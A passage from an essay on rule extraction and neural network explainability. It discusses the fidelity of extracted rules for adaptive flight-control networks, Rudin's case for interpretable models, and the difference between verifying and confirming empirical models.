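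Taylor and Darrah (2005), in *Rule extraction as a formal method*, argue that rule extraction counts as a formal method because it uses formal logic to describe a network for closer examination. That is a reasonable description of the notation, but not every extracted rule is as strong as a proof. For example, interval rules with 82% agreement are approximations even when they are written in formal logic.

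The project also led to broader guidance. In *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) list checks on training data, stopping criteria, output ranges and the sensitivity of outputs to inputs, followed by failure tests and an evaluation by pilots. They concentrate on networks that stop learning before use and do not claim to cover other networks fully. *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) supplements a 1998 IEEE standard on software verification. The 2025 ISO/IEC specification sets no minimum fidelity, so an engineer using extracted rules in a safety case has to justify the level required for that system.

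### When the network keeps learning

Extracted rules describe a network with particular weights. Mackall and colleagues recommend checking that the weights of a pre-trained network do not change when engineers load it into the aircraft. If the weights stay the same, rules extracted before the flight remain equally faithful. If the network learns in flight, its weights change and the rules may become less faithful.

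Suppose a dynamic cell structure has two units, at speeds of Mach 0.60 and Mach 0.80. The border between their cells is halfway, at 0.70, so a correct rule assigns a speed of 0.68 to the first unit. If the aircraft then flies at 0.72 for some time, the second unit moves towards 0.72 and, assuming the first unit stays fixed, the border moves towards 0.66. The speed of 0.68 eventually falls in the second unit's cell, which makes the rule false. The rule may have agreed with the network 100% of the time when it was extracted, but that figure applies only to the earlier weights.

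In this system the problem is most serious after damage. The network is supposed to learn new values when a control surface fails, so rules extracted before the damage no longer describe the network when an engineer would most want to know what it will do.

Darrah and colleagues suggest extracting rules repeatedly to follow how the network changes. This produces a useful record for studying a flight afterwards. During the flight, however, the network goes unexamined between extractions, and using the rules as a safeguard would require a person or program to check each new set before the network acts on what it has learned. Fixing the weights would keep the rules valid but remove the network's ability to adapt to damage.

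### Rudin's case for replacing the network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects the whole approach of justifying an opaque model with a separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use models they can read in the first place. Her argument presents rule extraction with a dilemma:

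- If the explanation matches the original model completely, nobody needs the original, and the explanation can replace it.
- If the explanation does not match completely, it is wrong about the model for some inputs. An explanation with 90% agreement is wrong 10% of the time, so people cannot trust it, and therefore cannot trust the model either.

Rudin argues that it is not enough for an explanation to give the same answers as the model, because it can use different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that courts in the United States use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could use race even if COMPAS does not. She would call such approximations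 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

She also disputes the belief that opaque models predict better, which is the main reason for tolerating them. On data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures of New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

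Rudin presents three if-then rules about age and past crimes that predict arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter each fact wrongly 1% of the time and the mistakes are independent, 73% of the forms contain at least one mistake. A short rule set gives staff fewer chances to make such mistakes and makes them easier to notice.

Her argument is convincing where a readable model performs as well as the network, because the network is then harder to check and offers no benefit in return. Rule extraction can provide the readable model, since TREPAN's trees were often more accurate than trees trained directly on the data.

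The inference from 90% agreement to no trust at all is weaker. A user can run both the rules and the network on each patient, and the program can report that it has no explanation when their answers differ. This check can detect the 10% of disagreements, though it doesn't reveal whether the network used the same features as the rules when the answers agree. An unreliable explanation also doesn't make the network unreliable. Tests on real cases may still provide good evidence that the network works, but the failed explanation adds nothing to that evidence.

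The dilemma also depends on the assumption that an explanation has to cover the whole model. An auditor may need to establish only a few things, such as that a network never recommends discharge when two vital signs are both beyond a stated limit. If a verifier proves this rule, it is exactly true of the network and short enough for a doctor to read, even if a complete exact rule set would have thousands of rules. The rule cannot replace the network, because it gives no answer for most patients, and proving it justifies confidence in only one aspect of the network's behaviour.

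Finding faults requires less fidelity still, because a reviewer can check each suspicious rule by querying the network. If the network follows only three of ten suspicious rules, checking the other seven takes some time, but the reviewer has found three real faults. Finding no suspicious rules does not show that the network is free of faults. A fault may lie among the cases on which the rules and the network disagree, or in a condition the network ignores, as in the legal-benefit experiment. Rudin adds that an explanation gives the developers a second model to troubleshoot.

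Replacing the network with a readable model is harder to defend when no readable model performs as well. For heart disease, TREPAN's tree was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the network. If that gap held in use, the tree would misdiagnose 27 more patients per 1,000, which could outweigh the benefit of being able to read it. But these figures date from the 1990s, and a better method might find a readable model that is as accurate as the network. Rudin makes a similar objection to comparing a tree learner from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

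Rudin accepts that some high-stakes tasks could require an opaque model, but writes that she has not yet encountered such a task in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Most of that work uses data with meaningful features, so it is weaker evidence about images or raw sensor signals. She argues that developers can make image classifiers partly interpretable without losing accuracy, but concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

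*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* makes the comparison she asks for, between two kinds of readable if-then model and a neural network, for choosing an airport in an emergency. Its data are 7,140 scenarios generated from a survey of professional pilots. A high score for any of these models would mean that it agrees with the pilots' stated preferences, but would not show that its choices lead to safer landings.

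### Agreement with data is confirmation, not proof

Replacing the network with the extracted rules would settle the first premise, since the rules would then be the model. The second premise, that the rules are right about the world, would remain, and it needs a different kind of evidence. Statements about a network with fixed weights can be proved because the network is a mathematical function, but statements about patients or aircraft cannot.

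Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that models of nature cannot be verified, meaning demonstrated to be true. They discuss models such as simulations of groundwater around a proposed nuclear waste site, but describe their principles as generic. Verification is possible only in a closed system, where all the components are known to be correct. Models of nature are never closed because they depend on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may fail in a new situation.

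Treating a successful prediction as proof is a logical mistake known as affirming the consequent:

1. If the model is right, its predictions will match the data.
2. Its predictions match the data.
3. Therefore the model is right.

The conclusion does not follow, because a different model might match the same data. Two errors in a model can also cancel out, so that it makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons.

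Successful predictions still count as evidence. Oreskes and colleagues call this confirmation, and argue that a model becomes more probable as the number and variety of its successful predictions increase. The asthma rule shows why variety matters. Suppose that asthma itself lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia in one model, and intensive care lowers it in another. At hospitals that send all asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, both models predict the same death rate, so data on 10,000 more of these patients would give no reason to prefer either model.

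Now suppose that another hospital gives patients with asthma ordinary care. The first model predicts that 5% of them will die there, and the second predicts 20%. If 4 of 20 such patients die, the result is

(0.20/0.05)⁴ · (0.80/0.95)¹⁶ ≈ 16

times as probable under the second model. These 20 patients help more than the 10,000 because the two models disagree about them. For an extracted rule, too, the most informative test cases are those where a competing rule predicts something else.

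Repeatedly adjusting a model in response to test results weakens those results as evidence. Oreskes and colleagues criticise modellers who fit a model to half of their data, test it on the other half, adjust it again and then call it verified. The second half has become part of the fitting. The forest-fire network based on the day of the week and rain has a similar problem. Elsarrar chose these two variables from 122 combinations by comparing test results, so the network's accuracy of 81.5% is probably partly due to luck. The next-best combination reached only 61.5%. New records that played no part in the choice would give a fairer estimate.

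Measuring a rule set's fidelity to its network closely resembles a check used in the earth sciences, where modellers often compare a computer's approximate solution of an equation with an exact one. Oreskes and colleagues, who suggest calling this "bench-marking", consider it an important test of the program but point out that agreement between the solutions doesn't show whether either describes reality. Similarly, a rule set that matches a network completely could share all its mistakes.

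These arguments apply to every empirical model, including the readable ones that Rudin prefers, so they are no reason to reject neural networks in particular. Not everyone accepts the strict use of "verification" and "validation" either. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecological modellers considered validation essential while others considered it impossible, partly because they defined it differently. Mackall and colleagues define verification as building the product according to its requirements, and validation as building the right product. Engineers can verify in this sense that a fixed network's outputs stay within a permitted range. They need flight tests and simulations of many different failures to find out whether those outputs keep a damaged aircraft under control, because that depends on the air, the aircraft and the damage.
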